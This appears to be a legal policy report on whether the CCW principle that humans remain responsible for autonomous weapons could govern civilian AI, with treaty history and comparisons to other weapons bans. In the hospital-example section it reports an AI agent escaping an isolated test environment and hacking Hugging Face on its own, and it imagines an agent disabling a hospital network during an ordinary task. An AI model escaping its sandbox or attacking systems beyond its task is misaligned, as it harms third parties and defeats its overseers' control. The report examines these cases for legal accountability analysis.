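# Whether the Human Responsibility Principle from the Autonomous Weapons Talks Can Govern Civilian AI in Peacetime

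## The principle, the law it belongs to and the question of moving it

The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a 1980 treaty under which states ban or restrict weapons that injure excessively or strike indiscriminately. It is a framework treaty with separate protocols for particular kinds of weapon, such as incendiaries or blinding lasers. Since 2014 its parties have also discussed autonomous weapon systems, meaning weapons that, once activated, select and engage targets without further human intervention. They have no protocol on these weapons, but in 2019 they agreed on eleven guiding principles. Principle (b), which this report calls the responsibility principle, holds that humans must remain responsible for decisions to use weapons, because accountability cannot pass to a machine.

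Diplomats wrote that sentence with war in mind. Private companies produce most frontier AI (the most capable general-purpose models and the agents that developers build on them) and run it in peacetime for civilian customers. But the idea that a machine cannot answer for what it does is not specific to war. This raises the question of whether the principle could also govern civilian AI, and which body of law could extend it that far.

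People who work on AI risk already treat weapons and civilian systems as related problems. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026) reports on a closed session in London in December 2025, where 76 experts from 16 countries discussed which AI risks nobody should permit. Participants raised lethal autonomous weapons alongside cyber-offensive capabilities, loss of control and the autonomous control of critical infrastructure. These ideas had notable support but did not represent a consensus. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), which is mainly about commercial software agents, goes further and counts an autonomous weapon as an "AI agent" too. That is a reasonable description of the technology, but the law for a battlefield drone differs a great deal from the law for an agent that books flights.

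### Wording and status

The Group of Governmental Experts, the CCW body that has discussed autonomous weapons since 2017 and works by consensus, settled the principle's wording in 2018. Its *Report of the 2018 session of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2018) lists the principle as one of ten "possible" guiding principles. In 2019, the Group dropped the word "possible" and added an eleventh principle, on human-machine interaction, as Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin recount in *The group of governmental experts on lethal autonomous weapon systems*. The CCW parties endorsed all eleven principles at their meeting in Geneva on 13–15 November 2019.

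The wording of the responsibility principle did not change between the two years. The CCW Meeting of High Contracting Parties' *Final report* (2019) reads: "Human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapons systems must be retained". The parties' reason, given in the same sentence, was that "accountability cannot be transferred to machines", and they added that this "should be considered across the entire life cycle of the weapons system".

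The principles are not legally binding, even though they use the word "must". The parties affirmed them "without prejudice to the result of future discussions" and addressed them to the Group's own continuing work. In *Critical Commentary on the "Guiding Principles"* (2019), Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British organisation that scrutinises weapons, concluded that the list is guidance for further work and not an end in itself. The Arms Control Association reports that the parties could not agree at the same November meeting to start a formal process towards a legal instrument.

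France and Germany also put the eleven principles, unchanged, into a declaration of the Alliance for Multilateralism, a political endorsement that encourages states to promote them worldwide. According to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, the principles then formed the basis of the Group's work in 2020. By September of that year, CCW parties from several regions were asking for a legally binding instrument (Human Rights Watch, 2021), which suggests they did not think they already had one. Jurist's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that the 128 parties gave the Group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to draft an instrument and postponed deciding whether it will be legally binding.

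The sentence still has some weight because the 2019 meeting adopted its report by consensus. The United States, Russia and China all took part, and they agree on little else about autonomous weapons.

### Four parts

The principle is short enough to take apart, and it helps to do so, because a legal route may carry some of it and drop the rest. It has four parts:

1. A machine cannot bear accountability.
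2. A human must keep it.
3. The human answers for decisions to use weapons.
4. The responsibility runs through the system's whole life cycle.

Hardly anyone disputes that machines cannot bear accountability. Dominique Lambert, a philosopher of science who addressed the Group in 2018, said that nobody can hold a machine accountable or penalise it. Moyes thought the point was arguably obvious but still useful to state, because even opponents of autonomous weapons forget this. They argue, for instance, that such weapons could not apply the rule of proportionality, which forbids attacks whose expected civilian harm would be excessive relative to the military gain. That rule binds people, so complaining that a weapon applies it badly treats the weapon as the one with the duty. Principle (i) on the 2019 list, which warns against anthropomorphising the technology, guards against the same mistake.

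The requirement that a human keep responsibility can be read in two ways. In 2018 the Group wrote that humans must "at all times remain accountable" for decisions on the use of force, and principle (d) refers to "a responsible chain of human command and control". Neither text specifies which human. Read strictly, the requirement calls for an individual person, so a law under which only a company pays would not satisfy it. Read more loosely, "human" just means "not a machine", and an institution run by people would be enough. The 2018 report gives the looser reading some support, since one approach it describes centres on the accountability "of States and humans". Much of the difficulty in applying the principle to civilian AI comes from this ambiguity.

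The responsibility is also narrow, since humans are responsible for decisions on the use of weapons systems, not for every harm a machine causes. The CCW's scope is limited too, and the Group has since redrafted the sentence, but the 2019 wording is itself narrow. Under principle (j), measures within the CCW should not hamper "peaceful uses of intelligent autonomous technologies".

The life-cycle part pulls the other way. In 2018 the Group listed the stages at which people and machine meet:

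- political direction before development
- research and development
- testing, evaluation and certification
- deployment, training, command and control
- use and abort
- assessment after use

Some delegations maintained that spreading human control over these stages does not dilute responsibility, because accountability applies at each one. Moyes, however, thought the life-cycle sentence added little without further elaboration, and feared that responsibility and accountability might become so distributed "that neither really fall anywhere at all". The life-cycle sentence is also worded more weakly, since the life cycle only *should* be considered, while responsibility *must* stay with humans.

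The parties also left a tension between the last two parts unresolved. An engineer who trains a targeting model years before a war is not deciding to use a weapon, yet her work falls within the life cycle. For civilian AI, the life-cycle part is probably the more useful of the two, since developers make choices about training, testing and release well before any particular harm.

### Responsibility and control

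From here on, responsibility means having to answer for an outcome, and control means being able to steer the system or stop it. The two often go together, but not always. One weapon that delegations discussed in 2018 was an anti-tank artillery round whose warhead carries two submunitions. Each scans an area 200 metres across, fires if it detects a target and otherwise destroys itself. A human chooses the target area, but after release nobody can steer the weapon or abort the attack. The weapon had been in service for fifteen years and had passed legal reviews in two states. Christopher Korpela, an American officer who spoke to the Group that August, gave the usual military view that the human commander is accountable for the use of force, whatever the weapon.

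States have found it much easier to agree on responsibility than on control. In 2019, most delegations wanted to speak of "human control". Australia and the United States objected that the term could mean different, even contradictory things, and the United States preferred "human judgement". Peldán Carlsson and Boulanin write that the Group removed "human control" as a stand-alone phrase from its final report at the insistence of the US delegation, despite criticism from Brazil and others. The responsibility principle stayed, but the text that the parties endorsed does not by itself oblige anyone to maintain human control.

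*Meaningful human command* (2023) argues that command, as distinct from control, can secure responsibility for how a technology is deployed without constant direct steering. *Artificial intelligence and machine learning in armed conflict*, a position paper of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), is much less optimistic about separating responsibility from control. It holds that combatants must make context-specific judgements when they attack, and that human agency in the decision to use force is necessary to uphold moral responsibility.

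Moyes describes the failure between these positions. An institution authorises a system with too much scope for action, and the commander remains accountable, only by rank, for outcomes that no one could reasonably blame on the commander. The same thing could easily happen in a company that makes a manager responsible for agents that the manager has no practical way to supervise.

### Who answers, and under which law

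"Responsibility" also covers several legal relationships. *Teaching AI, Ethics, Law and Policy* (2019) lists separate regimes for unlawful acts involving autonomous weapons, among them state responsibility, international criminal law, product liability and corporate criminal liability. For civilian AI it is enough to keep three apart:

| Who answers | To whom | Usual consequence |
|---|---|---|
| A state, for breaching international law | Mostly other states | A duty to stop and to make reparation |
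| An individual, for a crime | A criminal court | Punishment, normally on proof of a guilty state of mind |
| A company, in civil law | Injured people or a public authority | Damages, penalties or a court order |

One event can trigger all three, or none. The responsibility principle does not specify which of them it refers to. This was less of a problem for its drafters than it is for anyone who wants to apply it to civilian AI, because soldiers, commanders and the state already belong to one hierarchy.

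The drafters had international humanitarian law (IHL) in mind. IHL regulates the conduct of armed conflict and protects its victims. Its central rules require attackers to distinguish civilians from military targets, refrain from disproportionate attacks and take precautions. It applies only in armed conflict, meaning fighting between states or protracted organised violence involving armed groups. In the chair's summary of the 2019 talks, the CCW Group of Governmental Experts (2019) called its work "rooted in IHL language and concepts".

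Human rights law consists of treaties and custom that oblige states, in peace and war, to respect and protect the rights of people within their jurisdiction. Its positive obligations require a state to protect people from harm by others, including companies. Moyes noticed that the 2019 principles never mention human rights law, although it is a basic legal framework for weapons used outside warfare.

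The law of state responsibility is more abstract. It contains the general rules on when a state is responsible for a breach of international law and what it then owes, and it applies only once a state has broken some other rule. Much depends on attribution, the legal test for treating a person's or body's conduct as the conduct of a state. Even where a private person did the damage, a state may be responsible for failing in its own duty of due diligence, which requires it to take reasonable steps to prevent serious harm to other states from its territory or from activities it controls.

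Most frontier AI falls outside humanitarian law because its use is not part of an armed conflict. The same model would come under that law if an army used it to pick targets in a war. Mary Cummings, an engineer at Duke University, told the Group in 2018 that the civilian world dominated AI and that armed forces were going to multinational companies for help. The principle therefore applies to military uses, which are a smaller part of a technology that companies develop mostly for other purposes.

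### The hospital example

We can test each legal route against one hypothetical case. A private company in country A runs a commercial AI agent on an ordinary task. There is no armed conflict, no government is involved in the task, and nobody at the company has told the agent to attack anything. While doing the task, the agent breaks into the network of a hospital in country B and disables it, and patients die.

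Part of this has already happened. In July 2026 an OpenAI agent escaped a test environment meant to be isolated and, on its own, hacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, as Boone (2026) reports in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the whole intrusion to an autonomous agent system. The company could not yet identify the model behind it, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI announced on 21 July that the models were its own.

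Blycha and colleagues have a name for the general difficulty, the "legal attribution gap": current technical protocols can show that an agent exists and had permission to act, but not who bears legal responsibility for it. (Their "attribution" means finding the right legal person, of whatever kind. It is not the international lawyer's test for acts of state.)

The damage in July was modest. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports Hugging Face's finding that the intruder had reached five customer datasets, and OpenAI's statement that the incident did not affect service availability. In the hospital example, nobody orders the break-in either, but people die and two countries end up in a dispute.

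The legal response so far has been civil. On 16 November 2026 California's attorney general sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC under the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance rules, seeking court orders, the surrender of profits and penalties of $2,500 per violation. The attorney general assumes that the agents cannot be held responsible, and seeks to hold only the two organisations responsible, not any individual human.

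In the hospital case, the families might argue under human rights law that A, B or both failed in a positive obligation to protect life. B might bring a claim against A under the law of state responsibility, arguing either that the company's conduct is attributable to A or that A failed to exercise due diligence. States could also write the responsibility principle into a new instrument for civilian AI that specifies whether the company, someone who works for it or the state is responsible.

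## What the treaty text and the negotiating record say about scope

The CCW would not apply to the break-in at the hospital, and the reason is in its first article. Article 1 does not define war. It points to Article 2 of the 1949 Geneva Conventions, so the CCW and its protocols apply in whatever situations that article covers. (Lawyers call it "common" Article 2 because all four Geneva Conventions contain it.)

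Common Article 2 covers declared war, any other armed conflict between two or more state parties, and occupation of a party's territory, even if the occupier meets no resistance. Article 1 of the CCW adds wars in which a people fights colonial domination, alien occupation or a racist regime, a category taken from a 1977 protocol to the Geneva Conventions. The CCW of 1980 therefore left out nearly all civil wars.

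Civil wars come under common Article 3, which sets minimum rules for conflicts "not of an international character" on one state's territory. In 1996 the CCW parties rewrote the protocol on mines and booby-traps as Amended Protocol II and extended it to civil wars. In 2001 they amended Article 1 to extend the Convention as a whole to civil wars, though the amendment binds only the states that have accepted it.

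States extended the CCW's rules to civil wars but no further. Amended Protocol II does not apply to "internal disturbances and tensions, such as riots, isolated and sporadic acts of violence". The legal scholar Thompson Chengeta quotes this clause in *Is the Convention on Conventional Weapons the appropriate framework* to show how closely the CCW is tied to war. The 2001 amendment repeats the exclusion almost word for word, so states have twice considered violence short of war and deliberately excluded it.

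None of these articles defines "armed conflict". The standard definition comes from the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, in the case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with crimes against civilians. Tadić argued that no armed conflict had existed at the time and place of the alleged crimes. In October 1995 the tribunal's Appeals Chamber rejected that argument and held that an armed conflict exists whenever states resort to armed force against each other, or when there is "protracted armed violence" between a government and organised armed groups or between such groups. The threshold is lower between states, where many lawyers think even a brief exchange of fire is enough. Within a state, the violence has to be intense or prolonged and the armed groups need some organisation, which excludes riots and ordinary crime.

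The hospital example fails both tests, however many patients die, because country A has not used force against country B and the company is not an armed group engaged in protracted violence. The answer might change if A's armed forces had sent the agent, although lawyers still disagree about when a purely digital attack counts as armed force. It would not change if B were at war with someone else, because the Appeals Chamber asked whether the alleged crimes were closely related to the hostilities, and a commercial agent that goes wrong on an ordinary task has no relation to them.

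### How the subject lost its peacetime half

Autonomous weapons first came up at the UN in the Human Rights Council, which does not have these limits. Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer and then the UN's Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions, raised them there in 2013. His mandate covered unlawful killings outside war, so he considered how the weapons might be used there too. Armed drones had already moved "with ease into situations outside recognized battlefields", and Heyns expected autonomous weapons to follow. States could use them to suppress demonstrations, terrorise their own populations or fight "wars" against drugs. Heyns thought lawful use would be particularly difficult for police, because human rights law allows lethal force only as a last resort to protect life.

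In the report, Heyns also raised the concern behind the responsibility principle, that if such a weapon broke the law, it might be difficult or even impossible to hold any specific person legally responsible. That concern applied to both humanitarian law and human rights law, so at the start it covered police as well as soldiers.

Heyns asked for a high-level panel to assess whether existing international and domestic law was adequate. Later in 2013 the CCW parties agreed to something narrower, informal expert meetings on the subject "in the context of the objectives and purposes of the Convention", as Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* quotes the mandate. In 2016 they decided to form the Group of Governmental Experts. Chengeta treats the Group as the realisation of Heyns's proposal. This seems generous, since the 2013 mandate had already tied the discussion to the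 law of war.

In 2019 the chair of the GGE on lethal autonomous weapon systems recorded "a range of views" on whether human rights law was relevant. By December 2021 several delegations wanted the phrase "international human rights law" removed from the draft report. On 3 December Israel supported the deletion, calling the CCW "an IHL-focused framework" and arguing that the report should not mention legal frameworks outside the CCW's mandate. India said it could not accept the phrase anywhere in the text. Russia had already asked the Group to confine itself to "fully autonomous military systems".

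Israel was right about the Convention's scope, but it does not follow that the reference to human rights law had to be deleted. Human rights law also applies during armed conflict, so a report about war could mention it without covering peacetime. Under the 2022 mandate, in a document of the GGE on LAWS (2022), the Group should be guided by international law, "in particular" the UN Charter and humanitarian law, and by ethical perspectives. This wording does not mention human rights law, but does not exclude it either.

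### Could the CCW make a rule for all circumstances?

Chengeta, writing in a volume in Heyns's memory, thinks the CCW is the wrong place for a treaty on autonomous weapons. States could use these weapons in armed conflict, in counterterrorist strikes abroad where no armed conflict exists, and in law enforcement at home. Chengeta reads the CCW and its protocols as covering only armed conflict, so a CCW protocol would leave the police and most counterterrorist operations without a rule.

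A wartime ban does not automatically extend to peacetime. Chengeta gives the example of tear gas, which the Chemical Weapons Convention forbids as a method of warfare but allows for riot control. Chengeta accepts that states could write a second treaty for peacetime, but prefers a single comprehensive treaty because the problems are connected. Citing UN reports on racial discrimination, Chengeta also argues that force in policing and counterterrorism falls disproportionately on people of colour and Muslim communities, so choosing a forum that cannot deal with those settings is not neutral, because it would leave these groups unprotected.

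The 2001 amendment to the CCW already gives the parties a way to adopt a wider rule. Its last paragraph allows protocols adopted after 1 January 2002 to "apply, exclude or modify" the scope in Article 1 for their own purposes. On a natural reading, a protocol on autonomous weapons could cover policing without anyone reopening the Convention. Chengeta, who sees no legal room for a wider rule unless the parties change the Convention's scope and purpose, describes the CCW fairly as it stands but overstates the legal obstacle. The consensus rule stands in the way, because every party would have to go along with such a protocol, and in 2021 India would not accept even a mention of human rights law in a report.

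Arguments for wider coverage continue. In a working paper for the Group's August 2026 session, the ICRC (2026) warned that autonomous weapons designed for use against people might spread to "contexts beyond armed conflict" and to criminal or terrorist use.

Even a comprehensive treaty of this kind would apply only to weapons, which is a further problem for civilian AI that Chengeta had no reason to consider. The treaty would cover a police drone that selects its own targets, but not a commercial agent that disables a hospital while doing an office task. The responsibility principle is limited both to armed conflict and to weapons, and removing the first limit would leave the second in place.

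### The principle rewritten

While delegations argued about scope, the Group kept the principle and redrafted it. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) covers responsibility in its fifth section. The whole version was provisional, on the understanding that no part had consensus until every part did. The section's opening paragraph differs from the 2019 sentence in several ways.

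| | Principle (b), 2019 | Rolling text, December 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Who answers | Humans, not further specified | States, parties to armed conflict, and individuals |
| The verb | Responsibility "must be retained" | They "remain at all times responsible and accountable" |
| For what | Decisions on the use of weapons systems | Decisions "with regard to" lethal autonomous weapon systems |
| Under which law | Not specified | "applicable international law" |
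| Life cycle | "should be considered" | "should be considered" |

The biggest change is the list of who is responsible. It names both institutions and individual people, which resolves the ambiguity of "human" in the 2019 wording. The next paragraph requires states to "ensure individual accountability" in accordance with their obligations under humanitarian law, including through a responsible chain of human command and control. A state could not meet that requirement by paying compensation alone.

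But the list leaves out companies. A company is not a state, it is not normally a party to an armed conflict, and "individuals" in humanitarian law are people. The omission hardly matters for an army, where the state owns the weapon and employs whoever fires it, but it is serious for civilian AI, where a company is the most likely defendant. The wording could in principle cover a developer's engineer or chief executive, as individuals, but not the developer itself.

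Changing "decisions on the use" to decisions "with regard to" the weapon broadens the principle. It now covers the work of an engineer who trains a targeting model long before a war, which eases the tension in the 2019 wording between responsibility for use and responsibility across the life cycle. But the redraft covers only lethal autonomous weapons systems, whereas the 2019 sentence covered all weapons systems. Under the December text, a system need not kill anyone to qualify as a lethal autonomous weapons system, but it must include at least one weapon.

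Another paragraph would reach private conduct indirectly. States "must take all appropriate steps" to prevent and suppress violations of international law relating to these weapons by persons, or on territory, under their jurisdiction. A company that builds autonomous weapons operates on some state's territory, so that state would have to oversee it. This paragraph is the closest the rolling text comes to a model for civilian AI, but it covers only violations of international law, and a private developer whose agent misbehaves may not have committed one.

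Stop Killer Robots (2026), a coalition of non-governmental organisations, welcomed the section when the Group discussed it on 4 March 2026. The coalition insisted that chains of command must always be human and that nobody can be meaningfully responsible without meaningful human control.

### The final report of September 2026

UNODA, the UN's disarmament office, lists two drafts of the Group's final report, circulated on 7 July and 3 September 2026, and the report itself, CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The Group adopted the report by consensus on 4 September, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years.

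The responsibility principle was still in the draft the day before. In the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), an automatic transcript of the debate, Peru singled out the draft's "recognition that accountability cannot be transferred to machines" for support. The following week the Group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, presented the adopted report to the committee preparing the Review Conference. According to the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, also an automatic transcript, the ambassador listed measures on responsibility and accountability among the elements states had agreed. The two statements are good evidence that the principle survived in substance, but weaker evidence of its exact wording, because delegations rewrote a good deal of the text in between.

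IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026), citing a Washington Post investigation, reports that American and Russian diplomats spent nearly 15 hours revising the text behind closed doors on the last day. They removed requirements that autonomous weapons operate in a "predictable" and "reliable" way and that humans review targets identified by AI before an attack, along with a provision on ethical considerations. Austria later complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) was more favorable, calling the result a sufficient foundation for negotiations even though it did not reflect all the Group's progress.

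The references to law also seem to have narrowed. In the December text, human judgement and control serve to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL". Ambassador in den Bosch described the adopted requirement as one of compliance with "international law applicable in armed conflict". If that summary follows the report's wording, the clause is still broader than humanitarian law, because human rights law also applies in armed conflict. But it no longer leaves room for law unrelated to war, as the words "in particular" did. For anyone hoping to extend the principle to peacetime, that is a worse loss than a missing reference to human rights.

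A less publicised deletion supports the same conclusion. Under one paragraph of the December text, states were to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use in compliance with humanitarian law. Most of that activity takes place before any war, much of it in private companies. The draft of 3 September omitted the paragraph. Chile, Cuba, New Zealand and the Philippines recorded concern or regret, and New Zealand thought the Group could have kept the main substance in less prescriptive words.

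One understanding that the chair recorded on 4 September could widen the text slightly. Under it, whether a system counts as a lethal autonomous weapon depends on what the system can do, not on the purpose it was designed for. A developer could not escape the characterisation by pointing out that the software began as a civilian product, but the software would still have to be part of a weapon.

In the same session, according to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye said that in its view the elements in the report created no new legal obligations. Wherever the text used "must", Türkiye said, it reflected obligations that a state already had, and only to the extent that the state had them. Other states may read the report differently. Still, no state had to accept more than this to join the consensus, and the Group recommended that the Review Conference endorse the elements with the same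 reservation about future discussions that the parties had attached to the principles in 2019.

### The mandate of November 2026

The Review Conference then had to decide what to do with these elements. Løvold (2026) reports in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* that the Peruvian ambassador Elmer Schialer had proposed fifteen days of negotiation in each of the next two years and a draft protocol by 2028. Early in the week, a clear majority backed a legally binding protocol. According to Jurist, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

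The majority lost ground from then on. Magnus Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, follows the wording through the last night. Løvold clearly wants a treaty, but the account of the drafts is specific enough to be useful. On Friday afternoon the proposal was for a "framework protocol" to "specify" and "codify" humanitarian law, with new rules "where appropriate". By about two on Saturday morning it had become a mandate to "negotiate, by consensus, an instrument, including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to "negotiate" and to "prohibitions and restrictions". By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and "prohibitions and restrictions" was gone. The parties agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and will settle its legal force later.

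The mandate does not prevent the Group from giving the instrument a wider scope, but the record gives little reason to expect it. Even the compromises under discussion that Friday were about clarifying humanitarian law. Any state can keep peacetime out of the instrument by withholding consensus, and nobody in these talks has proposed including civilian AI.

### Is the principle a truism?

A sceptic could say that the drafting has preserved a platitude. No legal system treats a weapon as a legal subject, so accountability could never have passed to one, and a rule against the transfer forbids something impossible. The Group's own drafts partly support this objection. The December text has a separate sentence saying that humanitarian law imposes obligations on states, parties to armed conflict and individuals, "not on machines", which describes the law as it is. The change from "must be retained"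 to "remain" makes the principle look like a description too. If the sceptic is right, extending the principle to civilian AI would be very easy but not worth doing.

But the principle also requires a human to answer for the harm, which is not a truism. Suppose an autonomous system kills someone, the operator could not have foreseen it, the developer broke no rule, and the courts dismiss every claim. Nobody has transferred accountability to the machine, yet no human is accountable either. The principle that humans retain responsibility rules out this outcome, even though the outcome is consistent with the statement that machines are not legal subjects.

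Negotiators took that possibility seriously. In 2019 they disagreed about whether autonomy in weapons could lead to an "accountability gap", a disagreement that would make no sense if a responsible human were present by definition. The December text also contains a request for states to provide understandable interfaces, guidance and training in order "to promote human responsibility and accountability". These measures would be unnecessary if responsibility followed automatically.

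The reply works better in war than in peace, however, because responsibility can be "retained" only where it already exists. Military commanders answer to a hierarchy and to criminal courts, and under the principle, states should not let autonomous weapons erode that accountability. In the hospital example, there may be no such accountability to protect. If no law made anyone at the company personally answerable for what the agent did, a duty to retain human responsibility would change nothing. A civilian version would first have to create the responsibility and specify who bears it.

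## Earlier weapons rules that did and did not reach peacetime

States have banned some weapons only in war, others only for certain uses, and a few altogether, so the rules differ in how they apply in peacetime. They can be compared by what each one covers, what its text provides for peacetime, and whether it binds private people and companies and, if so, through which legal step.

### Expanding bullets

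An expanding bullet has a soft or hollow tip that flattens when it hits the body. In the late nineteenth century, British troops found that their new rifle bullet often passed straight through an enemy without stopping the attack. The ammunition factory at Dum Dum, near Calcutta, cut away the metal jacket at the tip to expose the lead. Longuet (2016) reports in *Permitted for law enforcement purposes but prohibited in the conduct of hostilities* that the original bullet left about 20% of its energy in the body and the modified one about 80%, which caused atrocious wounds.

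At the Hague Peace Conference of 1899, 22 states voted to ban expanding bullets. Britain and the United States voted against, and Portugal abstained. The case for the ban was that an army needs only to disable enemy soldiers, so a weapon that wounds them more severely than that requires serves no legitimate purpose.

The ban was narrow even in wartime. *Declaration (IV,3) concerning Expanding Bullets* bound the states that had joined it only "in the case of a war between two or more of them", and it lapsed if any other state entered the war. It therefore did not cover colonial campaigns, where armies were using the bullets. Chas (2026), in *Against the laws of humanity*, mentions India's north-western frontier and Sudan, and argues that military interests shaped the ban as much as ethics did. Lena Trabucco, a legal scholar writing for the Hoover Institution, says that many colonial powers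 thought the ban applied only to wars among European nations.

ICRC's *Expanding Bullets* concludes that the rule has since become customary law, which binds states whether or not they signed the Declaration, and that it also covers civil wars. The United States is a possible exception. The statute of the International Criminal Court lists the use of these bullets as a war crime, and many states have made it an offence under their own law. A court can therefore punish an individual for breaking a rule that in 1899 bound only governments. But these changes all concern armed conflict, and police forces in many countries still use expanding bullets.

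Police have practical reasons to use expanding bullets. A bullet that stays in a suspect's body will not hit a bystander behind, and it is more likely to stop the suspect from firing back. Police bullets are also weaker. A common pistol bullet leaves the barrel with about 490 joules of energy, compared with 3,136 for the modified British rifle bullet. According to figures that Longuet quotes, about 12% of people who get surgery for a 500-joule abdominal wound die, compared with more than half at 3,000 joules. Coupland and Loye (2003), in *The 1899 Hague Declaration concerning expanding bullets*, point out that the ban depends on how a bullet is constructed, and a police pistol round can fit that description without causing the wounds that alarmed the delegates in 1899.

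The energy argument does not cover police snipers, who sometimes fire expanding bullets from military rifles. A Swiss police sniper killed an armed man this way in March 2000. For such cases Longuet relies on the law about when to shoot, which is much stricter for police than for soldiers, even though police have more choice of bullet. A soldier may generally attack enemy combatants even if they pose no immediate threat, whereas police, as Heyns noted, may use lethal force only as a last resort.

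This defence is good for pistol ammunition but weaker for rifles, because a strict rule on when to shoot does nothing for the person the police do shoot. Either way, the ban remained limited to war partly because police have to protect bystanders from a particular attacker, and soldiers in battle usually do not. The stated reason for the responsibility principle, by contrast, applies to a commercial agent as much as to a weapon.

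### Tear gas

Chengeta gives the ban on tear gas as an example of a wartime ban that does not bind the police. Tear gas is the best-known riot control agent, a chemical that briefly irritates the eyes and airways. Longuet cites dosage and escalation as two reasons why the Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 treats soldiers and police differently.

The lethal dose of CS, a common tear gas, is at least 2,500 times the incapacitating dose, so the margin is wide when police use it in the open air. That margin shrinks quickly in combat. American troops in Vietnam used CS to drive people out of tunnels and bunkers, usually without knowing how large the space was. By one calculation, a single grenade in a shelter of ten cubic metres produced a lethal dose in under two minutes. A doctor working in Vietnam treated between twenty and thirty people exposed to high concentrations, and half of them died.

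Escalation is a danger mainly because soldiers under a gas attack have no time to identify the gas, so they may assume the worst and retaliate with something deadlier. Rioters are very unlikely to have a nerve agent to retaliate with. In peacetime, the escalation reason holds up better than the one about dosage, since 37 Egyptian detainees died in August 2013 after security forces fired tear gas into the van that held them.

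Whether tear gas is allowed depends on what it is used for, not on whether there is a war. Guards may use it on rioting prisoners of war during an armed conflict, because keeping order in a camp is not fighting. A 1975 American executive order goes further and permits it in rescues of downed aircrews. Longuet thinks this breaches the Convention when enemy forces are trying to capture the crew, because driving them off is combat.

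The ICRC also worries that police use of toxic chemicals could spread back into war. In *Toxic chemicals as weapons for law enforcement*, it warns of a "slippery slope" if police forces acquire chemicals stronger than tear gas, and asks states to rule them out in national law.

States could split a rule on AI by activity too, with one regime for selecting targets and another for everything else. But a split rule only works if some other law covers civilian uses. Police who use tear gas, for example, are still subject to human rights law on the use of force. Someone would have to show that comparable law already exists for commercial AI agents.

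### Bans that apply in peace and war

Some treaties avoid the problem by applying in both war and peace. Under the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972, states undertake "never in any circumstances" to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological weapons. The Chemical Weapons Convention and the 1997 convention banning anti-personnel mines use the words "never under any circumstances", and both also cover use and transfer. Most development, production and stockpiling happens in peacetime, some of it in private companies. Chengeta notes that the treaties on cluster munitions and nuclear weapons are equally broad, and that states adopted no treaty this broad within the CCW.

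Chemicals and biological agents, like AI, can be useful or deadly. Thiodiglycol, for example, is used in inks and dyes but also to make mustard gas. The drafters therefore prohibited such materials according to their purpose. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, a toxic chemical, or an ingredient used to make one, counts as a chemical weapon unless it is intended for a permitted purpose, such as industry, medicine or research, and its type and quantity fit that purpose. The biological convention likewise covers agents "of types and in quantities that have no justification for" peaceful purposes. This test, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, covers substances that nobody has invented yet and still allows ordinary industrial use.

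This looks like a good model for a general-purpose technology, but it would not help in the hospital example, because the company intended its agent for an ordinary commercial task and would pass a test of purpose. Looking at type and quantity makes the test more objective, since a firm with tonnes of nerve agent could hardly claim it was for research. An equivalent test for AI might be whether an agent has hacking abilities that its task does not need. But the criterion is meant for people who turn a technology into a weapon, which the company in the example did not do.

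The mine convention defines an anti-personnel mine by its design, as one that explodes from the presence, proximity or contact of a person. There is no civilian market for such a device, so the convention does not need a test of purpose.

All of these treaties bind states, so each state must act before the rules apply to a private chemist. Article VII of the Chemical Weapons Convention requires each state to forbid people and companies ("natural and legal persons") on its territory from doing anything the Convention forbids the state to do. The state must make these acts crimes, including when its own citizens commit them abroad. Article 9 of the mine convention also requires criminal penalties. The biological convention is vaguer and requires "any necessary measures" without mentioning criminal law.

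India, for example, gives Article I of the Chemical Weapons Convention domestic effect through a schedule to its implementing Act (*Provisions of the Convention Which Shall Have the Force of Law*, from NACWC, the Indian authority for the Convention). But Article I lists what "Each State Party" undertakes, so a prosecutor would need an ordinary criminal offence as well. The government also needed data from industry, and the reasons for the Act, reproduced by the legal database Indian Kanoon, mention collecting it continuously from industrial units across the country.

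| Rule | What the text provides for peacetime | Whom it reaches besides states | By what step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expanding bullets, 1899 | Nothing; it binds only in war | Individuals, for acts in armed conflict | National offences and the statute of the International Criminal Court |
| Tear gas, 1993 | Law enforcement is allowed | People and companies, for use in warfare | National criminal law |
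| Chemical weapons, 1993 | The ban applies "under any circumstances" | People and companies | National criminal law, which the treaty requires |
| Biological weapons, 1972 | The ban applies "in any circumstances" | Depends on national measures | National measures, not expressly criminal |
| Anti-personnel mines, 1997 | The ban applies "under any circumstances" | Persons under the state's jurisdiction | Criminal penalties, which the treaty requires |

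The CCW's rolling text is weaker on private conduct than these treaties. Its paragraph on "all appropriate steps" against violations by persons under a state's jurisdiction closely resembles Article 9 of the mine convention but omits the criminal penalties.

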